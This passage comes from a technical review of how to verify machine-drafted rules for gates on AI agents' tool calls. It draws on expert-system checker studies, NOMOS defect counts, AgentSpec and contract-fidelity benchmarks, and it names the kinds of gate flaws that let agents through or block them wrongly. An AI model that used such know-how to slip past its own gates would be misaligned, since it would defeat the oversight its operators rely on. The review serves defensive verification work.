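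Neither approach helps when the document is incomplete. Policies written for human staff often leave out what any employee would know. The refund policy doesn't limit customers to one refund per item, so R2 permits a $150 refund each time the agent asks. None of the 48 cases reveals this, because "already refunded" is not one of the conditions. If `get_order` returns an order's refund history, the test for unused inputs will report that no rule uses it. If no tool returns that information, someone who knows the business has to notice that the rule is missing.

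A drafting model might fill such an omission from its general knowledge, for example by adding a 30-day limit on returns because many shops have one. That would close the gap with a rule the shop never chose. *SAGE* (2026) describes a safer procedure for company guidelines, in which the system turns each gap into a specific question for the person responsible, and the answer can become a new rule. But the list of questions may be incomplete. In Dang and colleagues' comparison on four 5G procedures, Claude Opus 5 working without SpecLens fully identified only 14 of the 36 problems that SpecLens reported.

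## What the expert-system checkers found in practice

Every class of anomaly described so far has turned up in a real system, but single examples don't show what share of a system's errors a checker finds. Measuring that share requires knowing how many errors there are, so researchers can add plausible mistakes, called seeded faults, to a working system and count how many each method detects. They can also run a checker on a real system and judge its reports, which reveals genuine errors but not how many the checker missed.

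Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, looked for studies of either kind and found only five, all from the 1990s. Their designs differ so much that combining their results is almost impossible, so each needs to be weighed separately.

### A basic checker against manual testing

At the University of Minnesota, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai seeded faults into a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing at the specification, design and implementation stages. They then compared a static checker, which reads the rules without running them, with two kinds of manual testing. Function-based tests are chosen to cover what the system is supposed to do, and structure-based tests are chosen to exercise each part of the rule base.

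| Method | Specification faults found | Design faults found | Implementation faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Testing did better at every stage, but the comparison favoured it. The system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible in industry, and the checker only compared pairs of rules for conflict and redundancy. Preece therefore doesn't treat the study as clear evidence for or against more capable checkers. The study also didn't record which faults were found by more than one method, so it's unclear whether the checker caught anything the testers missed.

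The rules for a tool-call gate can be just as small. The refund draft has 48 cases once the agent has identified the customer, and someone who knows the shop's policy could check them all in an afternoon. For a policy of that size, the Minnesota result is a good reason to test every case. Structure-based testing did worst on specification faults, probably because cases chosen from the rules are poor at exposing a rule that correctly implements the wrong requirement. A model that misreads a policy makes this kind of mistake, so testers should choose cases from the policy as well as from the draft.

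### A NASA prototype, read and run

Rushby and Crow (1990) looked for real errors instead of seeding them in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*. They studied the NASA system that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, the astronauts' backpack. The system had 104 rules, and nobody had tested it exhaustively because its developers had intended it only as a demonstration.

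For the static analysis, Rushby and Crow read the rules and ran a cross-referencing program for CLIPS, the system's rule language. They found two rules with the same name, several misspelt facts, and four facts that rules asserted but no rule used. They also found four rules with "aah off" where the others had "aah on", the mistake that kept one of COVER's example rules from ever firing.

Running the system exposed different faults. Rushby and Crow divided the possible inputs into 11 groups, each made up of inputs the program should treat alike, and it failed on four of the groups. It went into an endless loop when there was no movement command. When there were several commands at once, it reported that everything was working without doing any tests, so it could miss a critical failure. In the other two failing groups, it reported a "coupled" failure before checking the second side of the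 unit.

They found the most serious problem while checking that the system carried out its recovery steps in the right order. Its behaviour didn't match their understanding of the rules, and experiments showed that the program worked only because this version of CLIPS happened to give priority to rules that came earlier in the file. The manual warned users not to rely on this. If certain rules changed places, the system could flag a faulty side as suspect, never test it, and report it as sound. Most checkers ignored rule order, so they could not detect this.

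The study's detection rate can't be calculated because nobody knew the total number of faults. The system was also an odd one to write as rules. Rushby and Crow rewrote 97 of its rules, which took up 1,467 lines, as a conventional program of about 100 lines.

### COVER on finished systems

At Concordia University, Preece and Shinghal ran their checker, COVER, on five systems whose developers had already tested and delivered them. Three were in everyday use. Concordia had built one of the five itself, and Preece's later count covers the other four:

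| | NASA backpack | TAPES (choosing adhesive tape) | DISPLAN (care planning) | DMS1 (Bell Canada faults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Conflict | 0 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Circularity | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gaps | 0 | 16 | 17 | 0 |
| Size (rules and similar objects) | 170 | 230 | 405 | 1,060 |

DISPLAN accounts for 66 of the 118 anomalies, while the largest system has only 17. Preece and Shinghal point out that only DISPLAN used variables extensively, such as "any category" of assessment. A rule with a variable covers many cases at once, which gives its author more chances to overlook one.

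The table counts anomalies, not errors, and one error can produce many reports. It also seems incomplete, since it lists no gaps for Bell Canada even though Preece and Shinghal describe a false alarm about a missing rule there. These counts therefore can't show how accurate COVER was.

According to Preece, COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in every system it checked, and developers corrected all the errors it revealed. The developers had already run their own test cases, so testing had missed these errors. The COVER study therefore showed that a checker can add something to testing, though it didn't measure how much. The Minnesota study could not show whether a checker adds anything.

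### Which anomalies signalled real errors

Preece and Shinghal also compared the reports with the errors behind them. The search for unsatisfiable conditions, unusable conclusions and unused inputs was the fastest, taking only seconds, and it produced the most useful reports. These anomalies were fairly common and usually pointed to a real error.

Three other types were mostly noise:

- **Subsumed rules**, when the engine tried the more specific rule first and so gave the right answer.
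- **Loops** that the designers had included on purpose.
- **Gaps** where the correct response was to do nothing.

This ranking should be adjusted somewhat for a tool-call gate. Subsumed permits deserve a closer look in Cedar, because its policies have no order that could account for them. Many reported gaps are still likely to be false alarms, because a gate that refuses by default is also "doing nothing" when no rule applies. In the refund draft, six of the eight uncovered cases were correct refusals.

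Conflicts were not among Preece and Shinghal's noisy types, but a gate may raise more false alarms about them, because ordinary exceptions, like the four in the refund draft, also appear as overlaps between a permit and a prohibition.

Systems with short chains of inference rarely had deep anomalies that the simpler searches had missed. Most gate rules lead directly from facts to a verdict, so the fast search and the comparison of rule pairs should find most of what a full search would.

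COVER didn't check numerical weights, but they seem to have been a rich source of errors. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, describe systems that attach two numbers to each rule linking evidence E to a hypothesis H:

S = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)
N = P(not E | H) / P(not E | not H)

S measures how strongly the presence of E supports H, and N measures how strongly its absence does. If E occurs in 80% of cases where H is true and 20% of cases where H is false, S is 4 and N is 0.25. S and N cannot both be above 1, because if E is more common when H is true, its absence must be less common when H is true. A program can check this without any information about the subject.

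O'Leary applied tests of this kind to published systems and found that almost all had misapplied the method or had unusual weights. Developers often chose reciprocal weights, such as 4 and 0.25, apparently because the symmetry looked natural. But unless the evidence makes no difference, such weights are correct only if the two percentages add up to 100, and there is usually no reason why they should.

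### People with and without a tool

Someone still has to read a checker's report, find the mistake behind it and dismiss the false alarms. SAIC, an American contractor, tested how well people do this in an experiment for the nuclear industry and its regulator. Its 1995 report, *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, describes the experiment as the first of its kind.

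Twenty people with backgrounds in nuclear engineering and software took part over three days. Ten worked on a system that tracked emergency procedures at one type of reactor, and ten on a system that assessed safety at another. Each used four methods in turn. In some, they traced each requirement to the part of the knowledge base that implemented it, and in others they inspected the knowledge base directly. Half the participants worked only by hand, while the other half also received an automated tool's results.

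Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, who ran the experiment, seeded faults in both systems. According to Preece's summary, the groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as those without one, in 18% less time, and reported half as many false ones. Groups using VERITE, an extended version of COVER, found 59% of the seeded faults, and those using MetaCheck found 69%.

If the groups with tools found about 60% to 70% of the faults, those without must have found roughly a third. These people were trained, knew there were faults to look for, and had a method for finding them. Someone asked to approve a machine-drafted policy between other tasks may do worse.

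The higher figure needs some caution because MetaCheck was not a working program. The experimenters simulated the output of an improved VERITE, using extra engineering information about the two systems. The groups were also small, with five people per system working by hand and five using tools. The study didn't compare either approach with running test cases.

### Three tools on one satellite system

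*Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, a University of Savoie study by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, came closest to a fair comparison of different methods. It used GIBUS, a 207-rule system that monitored satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. GIBUS's advice mattered because discharging a battery too far could produce hydrogen and even destroy the satellite.

People with experience debugging expert systems each prepared a set of about 25 faults, without regard to what the tools could find. The faults included misspellings, wrong values, missing conditions and deleted rules. These sets produced three faulty versions of GIBUS, and the original served as the correct version.

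The researchers ran three tools on each faulty version. A consistency checker called SACCO checked for redundancy, loops and invalid values. A completeness checker checked for facts and rules that had become disconnected from the rest of the system. A testing tool, SYCOJET, generated up to 38 test cases, which exercised about 46% of the rules.

| Tool | Smallest share of faults found in any version | Time to analyse the results, per version |
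|---|---|---|
| SACCO (consistency) | Over 35% | About 2 hours |
| Completeness checker | Over 27% | About half a day |
| SYCOJET (testing) | 31% | 2 days |

No single tool reliably found half the faults, but together the tools found at least 61% in every version. The published percentages imply totals of 16 out of 26 faults, 22 out of 26 and 17 out of 25. Without SACCO, another 12% of the faults would have gone unnoticed, and without the test cases, another 16%.

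Accounts differ on how often the tools found the same faults. Preece's later review reports that less than 29% of detected faults were found by more than one tool. The original paper gives 50%, 36% and 47% for the three versions, although it counts some faults more than once. Even on the higher figures, at least half of the detected faults were each found by only one tool, so both accounts support combining methods.

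SACCO caught every duplicated rule and most wrong values. The completeness checker was best at detecting deleted rules, finding all of them in two versions and two out of three in the other. No tool found a duplicated or slightly altered condition.

Wrong numbers were especially hard to detect. Neither checker looked for them, and SYCOJET didn't generate cases at the exact values where a rule begins or stops applying. The refund draft's "under 200" is a wrong number that a search for gaps reveals only because the rule for larger refunds has the right limit. If the model had written "under 250" and "over 250", the search would find only a gap at exactly $250. It wouldn't show that refunds between $200 and $250 were now possible without a manager's approval, but a test at $201 would.

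The design relied on a correct version, which doesn't exist in real use. Preece and colleagues discarded an anomaly as a false alarm if it also appeared in the correct version, but in real use someone has to judge every report. The correct version also supplied the expected result for each test case, which an expert would normally spend a lot of time working out. All three methods therefore take more work in practice than the table suggests.

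SACCO could have done better with more information about which conditions were incompatible. Two interviews of about four hours each with experts from the space agency produced few such facts, partly because the interviews took place long after the system was built and the experts had forgotten the details. The researchers therefore used only the checks that needed little of this knowledge. For a machine-drafted policy, it makes sense to ask the author which conditions are incompatible while the policy is being written.

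### Why most developers did without checkers

Preece cites O'Leary's 1991 survey of people who built expert systems for business, in which inspection was the most common way of checking a knowledge base. This usually meant asking a specialist to proofread the rules. Preece considers inspection arguably the least reliable method because it is only human proofreading, and the SAIC results support this view.

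Surveys from the time found that developers spent their whole validation budget, and sometimes more, and considered correctness and completeness among the hardest things to check. Yet few of them used the tools designed to check these properties. Preece and colleagues blame this partly on the lack of evidence that the tools worked. A developer couldn't look up which faults a checker would find, or how long it would take to go through the results.

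O'Keefe and O'Leary called it debatable whether automated checking tools would become common. Some researchers thought that engineers should design consistent knowledge bases from the start instead of relying on a tool to remove mistakes later. Some expert-system packages already included simple checking features, such as reporting undeclared terms or letting developers declare that two values could not both be true. Preece and Shinghal complained that many popular packages still lacked the checks that had proved most useful, even though those checks were quick to run.

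The field remained active until the end of the decade. *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2000) reports on a European meeting held in 1999. The field then shrank, probably for several reasons. Most checkers worked only with certain rule languages and made strict assumptions about how the engine applied the rules, while developers were moving to systems that mixed rules with objects. The more powerful checks also needed declarations from experts who had little time. O'Keefe and O'Leary warned that EVA's declarations could become larger than the knowledge base they were meant to check. Companies' interests were changing too, and Preece later presented the same methods as a way to check an organisation's stored knowledge.

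Several of these obstacles are smaller for agent policies because the tool schema already supplies many of the declarations and a drafting service can run the checks automatically, but someone still has to judge the reports.

### The shortage of error data

Preece wanted a much larger study. Researchers would collect many kinds of knowledge base, identify the mistakes people make in real projects, and seed them into each system. They would then apply every method to every faulty version enough times to get statistically reliable results. One obstacle was that reliable information about real errors was hard to obtain, partly because engineers didn't want to advertise their failures.

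The shortage is visible in the studies. SRI and Concordia both used the NASA backpack system, and *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes how Lockheed's developers also used it to try out EVA. Much of the field's evidence about real faults therefore came from one small demonstration program. In the other studies, researchers had to decide which faults were plausible, and a detection rate depends on that choice as much as on the tool. If the Savoie team had seeded mainly wrong numbers, all three tools would have had low detection rates.

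Preece also found no measurements of cross-reference verification, which checks that descriptions of a system at different levels agree. Of the methods he lists, this is the closest to comparing a draft with the policy behind it. The SAIC participants did some of this checking when they traced requirements to rules, but Preece's summary doesn't include separate results for it.

Machine drafting makes error data much easier to collect. Researchers can have a model translate the same policy hundreds of times, record its mistakes, and seed those instead of guessed ones. But they still need a correct version of the rules to compare the drafts with, and someone who understands the policy has to write or approve it.

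## How often drafted agent rules are defective

Yu and colleagues collected error data of this kind while building NOMOS, their compiler for gate rules. They didn't need a correct version for comparison because they counted structural defects, which stop a rule from working properly whatever the policy says. For instance, a gate that blocks the login tool until the customer has logged in is defective under any shop's policy.

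The study compiled two policies from τ²-bench, one for an airline and one for an online shop. The drafting model was gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own machines.

### Four passes from policy to rules

NOMOS compiles a policy in four passes, and only Extract uses a language model:

1. **Parse** splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. **Extract** has the model turn each clause into candidate rules.
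3. **Resolve** checks every candidate against the list of tools and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. **Materialize** writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

During extraction, the model can only complete the phrase "block when..." using conditions that people prepared in advance (34 across three customer-service domains). The program then classifies the result as a "forbidden" rule or a "precondition". In an earlier version, the model wrote more freely, and some of its rules blocked exactly what the policy permitted. These reversals disappeared once Yu and colleagues restricted the model to the set phrase. But the model still chooses which tools each condition guards, and most structural defects come from that choice.

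People also prepare two tables for Resolve. One lists the tools that can clear a condition (end the block it causes). The other lists the arguments that a condition reads.

### The static check, line by line

Resolve receives a condition π and the set T of tools that the model wants it to guard. S is the set of tools that exist in the domain, W contains those that change something, and P(t) is the set of arguments that tool t accepts. Clears(π) and Reads(π) are the entries for π in the two tables. The check then runs in this order:

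1. **Unknown condition.** If π is not in the vocabulary, reject the candidate.
2. **Condition that no tool can clear.** If Clears(π) lists some tools but none of them is in S, reject the candidate. The airline has no authentication tool, so a rule that waits for authentication would block its tools forever.
3. **Tools that do not exist.** T ← T ∩ S. If the model wrote "every tool", Resolve accepts this only for conditions that make sense for any tool, such as authentication.
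4. **Confirmation attached to read-only tools.** If π concerns the customer's confirmation, T ← T ∩ W. The model had attached the airline's confirmation rule to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so an agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status.
5. **Argument that the tool does not take.** If π reads any arguments, remove every tool t for which Reads(π) ∩ P(t) = ∅. Such a rule has nothing to evaluate, and in the τ²-bench gate it would block the tool permanently.
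6. **Tool that guards its own release.** T ← T \ Clears(π).
7. **Nothing left.** If T is now empty, reject the candidate. Otherwise, pass it on to the vote among the five samples.

Every step compares lists of names, so the check takes milliseconds and needs no solver. The gate repeats most of the check whenever it loads a rule file, so it covers hand-edited files too.

### What the check found

| Structural defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Online shop (53 candidates) |
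|---|---|---|
| Condition that no tool can clear | 5 | 0 |
| "Every tool", with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Confirmation attached to read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Argument that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Tool that guards its own release | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |

No candidate referred to a tool that doesn't exist. Resolve repaired five candidates in each domain and rejected the other 26. The vote then removed four more and the compiler merged duplicates, leaving 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules.

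These percentages count repeated mistakes separately. The model read each policy five times, so one misreading can count five times. In five of the airline's eight argument errors, the model attached the same insurance clause to the same tool. But correct rules also repeat, since 52 airline candidates merged into 10 rules.

To find out what would have reached the gate without the check, Yu and colleagues drew a separate pool of 69 airline and 46 shop candidates and compiled it with parts of the check switched off:

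| Part switched off | Airline rules (inoperable) | Shop rules (inoperable) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Tool that guards its own release | 8 (0) | 4 (1) |
| Argument that the tool does not take | 10 (3) | 4 (0) |
| Condition that no tool can clear | 9 (1) | 4 (0) |
| Everything, including the vote | 14 (8) | 5 (3) |

Without any checking, most of the rules in both domains could never have worked, and one of the shop's rules would have stopped every conversation. The zeros in the top row are unsurprising, because Resolve tests for the same three defects that Yu and colleagues use to classify a rule as inoperable. The experiment therefore confirms that the check removes those defects, but not that the remaining rules are right.

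A larger, frontier model made fewer of these mistakes. Of its 91 candidate rules for the airline, six read an argument that the tool did not take. It also drafted an authentication rule covering all 14 airline tools. That rule got into the finished file, and only the check at loading kept the gate from refusing every call. Agents completed 46.4% of tasks with the frontier model's rules and 47.6% with the small model's, a difference well within chance for 50 tasks.

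### Replaying rules over recorded conversations

The telephone company's rule, which forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, passed every static check. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the rules over recordings of an agent working without a gate.

The replay computes what the gate would have decided for every tool call in conversations where the agent completed its task. It tracks facts as the live gate would. For example, a customer's "yes" covers one change and then expires. For each pair of a rule and a tool, the replay then calculates the share of calls that the rule would have refused. A sound rule should seldom block calls that led to a successful result, so the replay flags any pair where the rule refuses at least 90% of calls.

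The telephone company's rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, well over that threshold, and about half of the 96 successful conversations included such a request. The same condition applied to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, but it blocked none of that tool's 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a restriction that made sense for that tool, so Yu and colleagues recommend repairing individual pairings of condition and tool.

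This is the only bad pairing that the replay has flagged, and Yu and colleagues set the 90% threshold knowing about this case. No airline or shop pairing reached the threshold, so nobody knows what share of bad pairings the method would catch. The highest refusal rates were 5 of 6 bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes. Most of these refusals arose because the recorded agent had made several changes after a single "yes". A live agent could have asked again after a refusal, but a recorded one can't. The replay also can't expose a rule that is too loose, because such a rule refuses nothing.

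### Errors that passed both tests

One of the surviving rules came from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The rule blocks the tool that changes flights, but that tool also changes cabins, which another clause allows even for basic economy. In the replay, the rule blocked 15 attempts to change only the cabin, and Yu and colleagues confirmed that at least four of them should have been allowed. Their handwritten rules, which they used as an independent measure of violations, contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it.

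The shop's confirmation rule, by contrast, left out the tool that changes a customer's address, and calls to that tool account for 9 of the 40 violations that got past the gate. The compiler also produced no candidate rules from two of the airline policy's eight sections and four of the shop policy's twelve. A defect rate covers only the rules the model drafted, so it doesn't count clauses the model skipped.

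The check also does not cover combinations of rules. Yu and colleagues wrote a file with two rules that block each other, and it loaded without an error.

The vocabulary can also be wrong, because people write the program behind each condition and Resolve does not check it. One condition, used in a set of travel tasks, is meant to check whether the user asked for a change. It looks for verbs such as "update" or "pay". When a user asked the agent to "add an event", the gate refused this legitimate request because it contained none of the listed verbs.

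### Old anomaly classes and new defects

Many of these defects would have been familiar to the builders of COVER:

| Defect in a drafted gate rule | Expert-system class |
|---|---|
| Unknown condition, condition that no tool can clear, argument that the tool does not take | Redundancy (a condition that nothing can satisfy) |
| Tool that guards its own release | Circularity |
| Two rules that require different order statuses for the same tool | Conflict |
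| Policy clause without a rule | Gap, if it leaves a case without a verdict |
| Confirmation on read-only tools, "every tool" | None |
| Rule that works but reverses or overextends its clause | None |

By this grouping, 18 of the 36 structural defects belong to the old classes. The other 18 are new, and all are errors of scope, in which the condition makes sense but the rule applies it to too many tools. The closest precedent is ONCOCIN, where people sometimes assigned a rule to the wrong context. Its checker detected this only if the misplaced rule conflicted with another rule or duplicated it. Resolve can test scope directly because a tool list records which tools change something.

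Some familiar defects also do more harm in a gate. For example, a rule whose condition can never be true usually does nothing in an expert system, but in a gate it can make a tool unusable.

Conflicts were rare in the NOMOS drafts, partly because the rules can only block. If one rule requires an order to be pending before a tool can run and another requires the same order to be delivered, the gate exempts the tool from both rules when it loads the file. This ends the deadlock but leaves the tool without the protection of either rule.

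### Generated rules for code, robots and cars

In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun measured how many dangerous actions generated rules stop, instead of how many rules are defective. They gave OpenAI's o1 model a description of each agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for two of the agents, a tenth of the risky scenarios as examples. They then tested its rules on the remaining scenarios:

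| Agent | Generated rules | Risky scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 25 | 87.26% |
| Controls a household robot | 10 | 95.56% |
| Drives a car | 6 | 5 of 8 |

The 95.56% is the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is normally called recall. Wang and colleagues call it "precision", and Yu and colleagues repeat the label, but precision is the share of stopped actions that were really risky. Wang and colleagues also report a "recall" of 70.96%, using safe versions of the same tasks, without giving a formula. This can't be the share of risky cases stopped, since that is 95.56%. It may be the share of safe tasks that the rules allowed, in which case the rules blocked about 29% of safe tasks.

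A drafted rule can also score well even though it is too broad. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A total ban would still stop the 96 risky household scenarios, out of 250, that the handwritten pouring rule stops.

Other generated rules were too loose. A rule to protect system files covered only the files named in the examples. Another, for driving in fog or rain, limited speed in the fast lane but not in the others. All these rules ran, and a structural check like NOMOS's would probably have passed them, because the mistakes are in what the conditions mean.

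### Access-control policies rebuilt from their own descriptions

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested meaning directly. Access-control policies decide who may do what with files and services in a company's cloud account. Vatsa and colleagues took 587 such policies for AWS and had a model explain each in English. In a fresh session, the same model wrote a new policy from its explanation. If P is the original and P′ the reconstruction, the two are equivalent when neither of these formulas has a solution:

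P ∧ ¬P′
¬P ∧ P′

A solution to the first is a request that only the original policy allows, and a solution to the second is one that only the reconstruction allows. The best model, Grok 3, rebuilt 93.7% of the policies exactly and changed the meaning of the remaining 37 or so. Most of the other reasoning models rebuilt at least 86.4% exactly, but one scored only 36.0%. Models without extended reasoning ranged from 15.4% to 45.8%.

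The test was easier than drafting from a company's own policy, because a description written from a formal policy is likely to contain the precise names and conditions that the formal version needs. Still, the models introduced errors that no syntax check would catch. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a policy that should let developers read `project-data/*`. A model might instead write `project-*`, which is valid but also lets them read every other folder whose name starts with `project-`.

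Even with the formal policy in front of them, the reasoning models correctly predicted whether it would allow a request in only 59.1% to 67.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The English explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were also very similar, even for the model that most often changed the meaning, so a reviewer who compared only those explanations could have missed the change.

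### Generated Prolog knowledge bases

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) report much higher figures in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They had models write expert systems in Prolog, a logic programming language, on subjects such as Plato and the French Revolution, then checked ten random lines from each of 25 files against reference works. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 248 of 250 lines right and GPT-4.1 got 249. Claude's two errors were a wrong year and a recursive relation. Another 25 files, all by GPT-4.1, loaded and answered a simple query without errors.

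These systems consist mostly of separate facts, such as who wrote a book, about subjects that encyclopedias cover well. Garrido-Merchán and Puente did not look for conflicts, redundant rules or gaps. A gate rule can fail even when each of its parts is correct, because the condition, the tool and the tool's arguments also have to fit together. Their 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about rules for agents.

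### Policy compilers that report no defect rates

Two other systems could have supplied comparable figures. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (an earlier version was titled *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*) describes FORGE, which uses a model to translate policies into Datalog. Before deployment, users can search the Datalog rules for contradictions, redundancy and subsumption, and ask when the gate would block a sensitive action. They can also check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the policy text. The paper warns that the model may drop a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule with no source, but it doesn't report how often these errors occurred.

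Mondl and colleagues give no defect counts either, but they print their Cedar rules for medical records, about 40 in all, and the text shows that at least three are redundant. Rule 2.4 blocks tools that change a record while a flag called `pending_write_confirmed` is false. Rule 5.1 blocks the same tools whenever the flag is false or missing, so rule 2.4 is redundant. In a replay of recorded sessions, these two rules fired 416 times each. Rules 5.2 and 5.11 are also redundant because a broader rule covers both.

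The overlap between 2.4 and 5.1 reflects a more serious problem, which is that neither rule checks whether the user saw the content of the change. The policy behind 2.4 requires the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation, while the policy behind 5.1 requires confirmation of the exact content. According to comments in the code, the flag becomes true once the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. An agent could therefore confirm the right patient and then record something the user never approved.

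Two of the rules also conflict. One forbids marking an order as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. The other forbids any priority except "stat", the medical term for immediately. If the user didn't ask for urgency, the gate blocks an order marked "stat" under the first rule and an order marked "routine" under the second, so only an order with no priority can go through. Only the first rule is in the policy. A model copied the second from software that an earlier team had written for the same benchmark, and that rule fired 280 times in the replay.

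Mondl and colleagues' checker tests for vacuous and conflicting rules. It would not flag these rules, because each one can fire and some orders still get through. Comparing the forbid rules in pairs, as the checkers of the 1980s did, would have found the redundant ones. These examples come from reading one published file, so they show that such anomalies survive in machine-drafted rules, but not how often.

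### How far the rates apply

The NOMOS percentages are poor predictors of another policy's defect rate. With the same model and method, the airline's rate was almost three times the shop's. Some of the difference comes from the domains, since a rule about authentication is a defect only where no tool can authenticate anyone. Yu and colleagues also identified the defect classes partly from the drafts in which they counted them, so another policy may contain structural defects that their check doesn't cover.

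The absence of invented names may not generalize either. The NOMOS model picked its conditions from a fixed list, while a model that writes Cedar or Datalog freely has more chances to refer to something that doesn't exist. However, a schema check catches most of these errors immediately.

Mismatches between rules and tools seem to be a general problem. They appeared in drafts from both the small model and the frontier model. Yu and colleagues also compiled four one-page security policies of their own for the AgentDojo benchmark, and three of them produced a rule that read an argument that some of the tools it applied to did not take.

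Skipping the check would be unsafe even if the defect rate were low, because a draft with few defects can still do serious damage. The frontier model's single authentication rule would have disabled the whole airline agent. A draft with no structural defects also may not follow the policy, as the basic-economy rule shows. The small model needed only 40 calls to compile the airline policy, so a company can measure the rate of structural defects on its own policy instead of relying on someone else's figure. Checking how many of the surviving rules have the right meaning takes more work, because someone has to compare them with the policy text.

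## Whether a formal rule means what the policy says

Suppose the shop fixes every fault the checks found in its refund draft. The agent can now look up customers, R2 covers a refund of exactly $200, and someone has decided what happens to damaged final-sale items. The gate will still allow refunds it shouldn't, because two of the rules don't match the policy.

P2 allows small refunds if the item "was returned". R2 requires only that the customer has requested a return, so a customer can ask to return a $150 kettle, collect the refund and keep the kettle. P3 requires a manager's approval for refunds over $200, but R3 allows the refund on approval alone, so a customer can get an approved $300 refund without returning anything, even if the manager assumed that the item was on its way back.

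No anomaly check would flag either mistake. Both rules can fire, and neither contradicts another rule or leaves a new gap. The mistake in R3 also hides another defect. P3 is a restriction, so a closer translation would be a prohibition:

amount over 200 ∧ ¬manager approved → forbid `refund`

A comparison of rule pairs would then report a clash with R5, which permits a refund for any damaged item. If a $900 television arrives broken and no manager has approved the refund, P5 requires the shop to pay and P3 requires it to wait, so the shop would have to decide which clause gives way. Because the model wrote P3 as a permission, it can't clash with R5, and the gate refunds the television without any approval. (The shop would also need a permit for large refunds on returned items, since a prohibition by itself never allows anything.)

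### Too loose and too strict

Two sets are enough to define fidelity exactly. Let I be the set of behaviours that the author meant to allow, and A the set that the specification admits:

- **Faithful:** A = I
- **Too loose:** A \ I ≠ ∅, so the specification admits something the author didn't intend.
- **Too strict:** I \ A ≠ ∅, so the specification rules out something the author did intend.

A rule can be too loose in some cases and too strict in others. R2 is too loose for the customer who requests a return but keeps the kettle, and too strict for one who posts it back without requesting a return first.

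Most measurements of fidelity come from specifications for programs, which researchers call contracts. A contract has a precondition, which determines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which determines the outputs it allows. Either part can be too loose or too strict. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that switches the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's postcondition was too loose because it required only that a small letter become some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". Its precondition was too strict because it excluded characters such as "+", which the program handles correctly.

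Papers often call these properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it isn't too strict and complete if it isn't too loose. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words the other way round. The results below use "too strict" and "too loose" instead.

### Right answers and altered answers

A reviewer can test whether a specification is too strict by collecting cases with known right answers and checking that it accepts them. The reviewer can also alter those answers and check that the specification rejects them, which tests whether it is too loose.

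Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, it accepts the right answer, 2, 3, but also an empty list, which has no elements that could break the rule. The specification needed "if and only if" where it had "only if". R3 has a similar error because it allows a large refund if a manager approves, while P3 allows one only if a manager approves.

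Misu and colleagues automated these tests for Java programs. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a correct program on many inputs and record its outputs, along with any inputs that make it fail.
2. Replace the program with a stub that fixes one input and one output.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that proves statements about code, to prove that the contract accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds, leave the pair out of the score.
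4. Alter the output in up to five ways (for a whole number, by adding or subtracting 1 or 2, or replacing it with 0) and repeat.

The recorded inputs also test the precondition, so each contract gets four scores, which show whether each part is too loose or too strict.

The test covered nearly 15,000 contracts that a verifier had already accepted as consistent with their programs. Most came from language models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones. More contracts were too loose than too strict, and 22.7% had no postcondition, so they allowed any output.

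A verifier's approval can be misleading. Houdini, an older tool that builds contracts from templates, had the highest acceptance rate, 94.2% on one benchmark. But in 90.7% of its accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. These contracts passed vacuously, like the hardware requirements whose conditions never arose.

The models in this study could read each program's code, so the scores measure how well the contracts match the code, not what anyone wanted the program to do. A contract that accurately describes a faulty program would score well.

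### Tracing the 39.5% figure

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) tested a task closer to drafting from a policy. They gave models a Python function's name, arguments and written description, but not its code. Each model wrote ten contracts for each of 164 small problems. A contract counted as free of false alarms if a verifier, given a correct program and 60 seconds, found no violation of the contract and no invalid input that the contract accepted.

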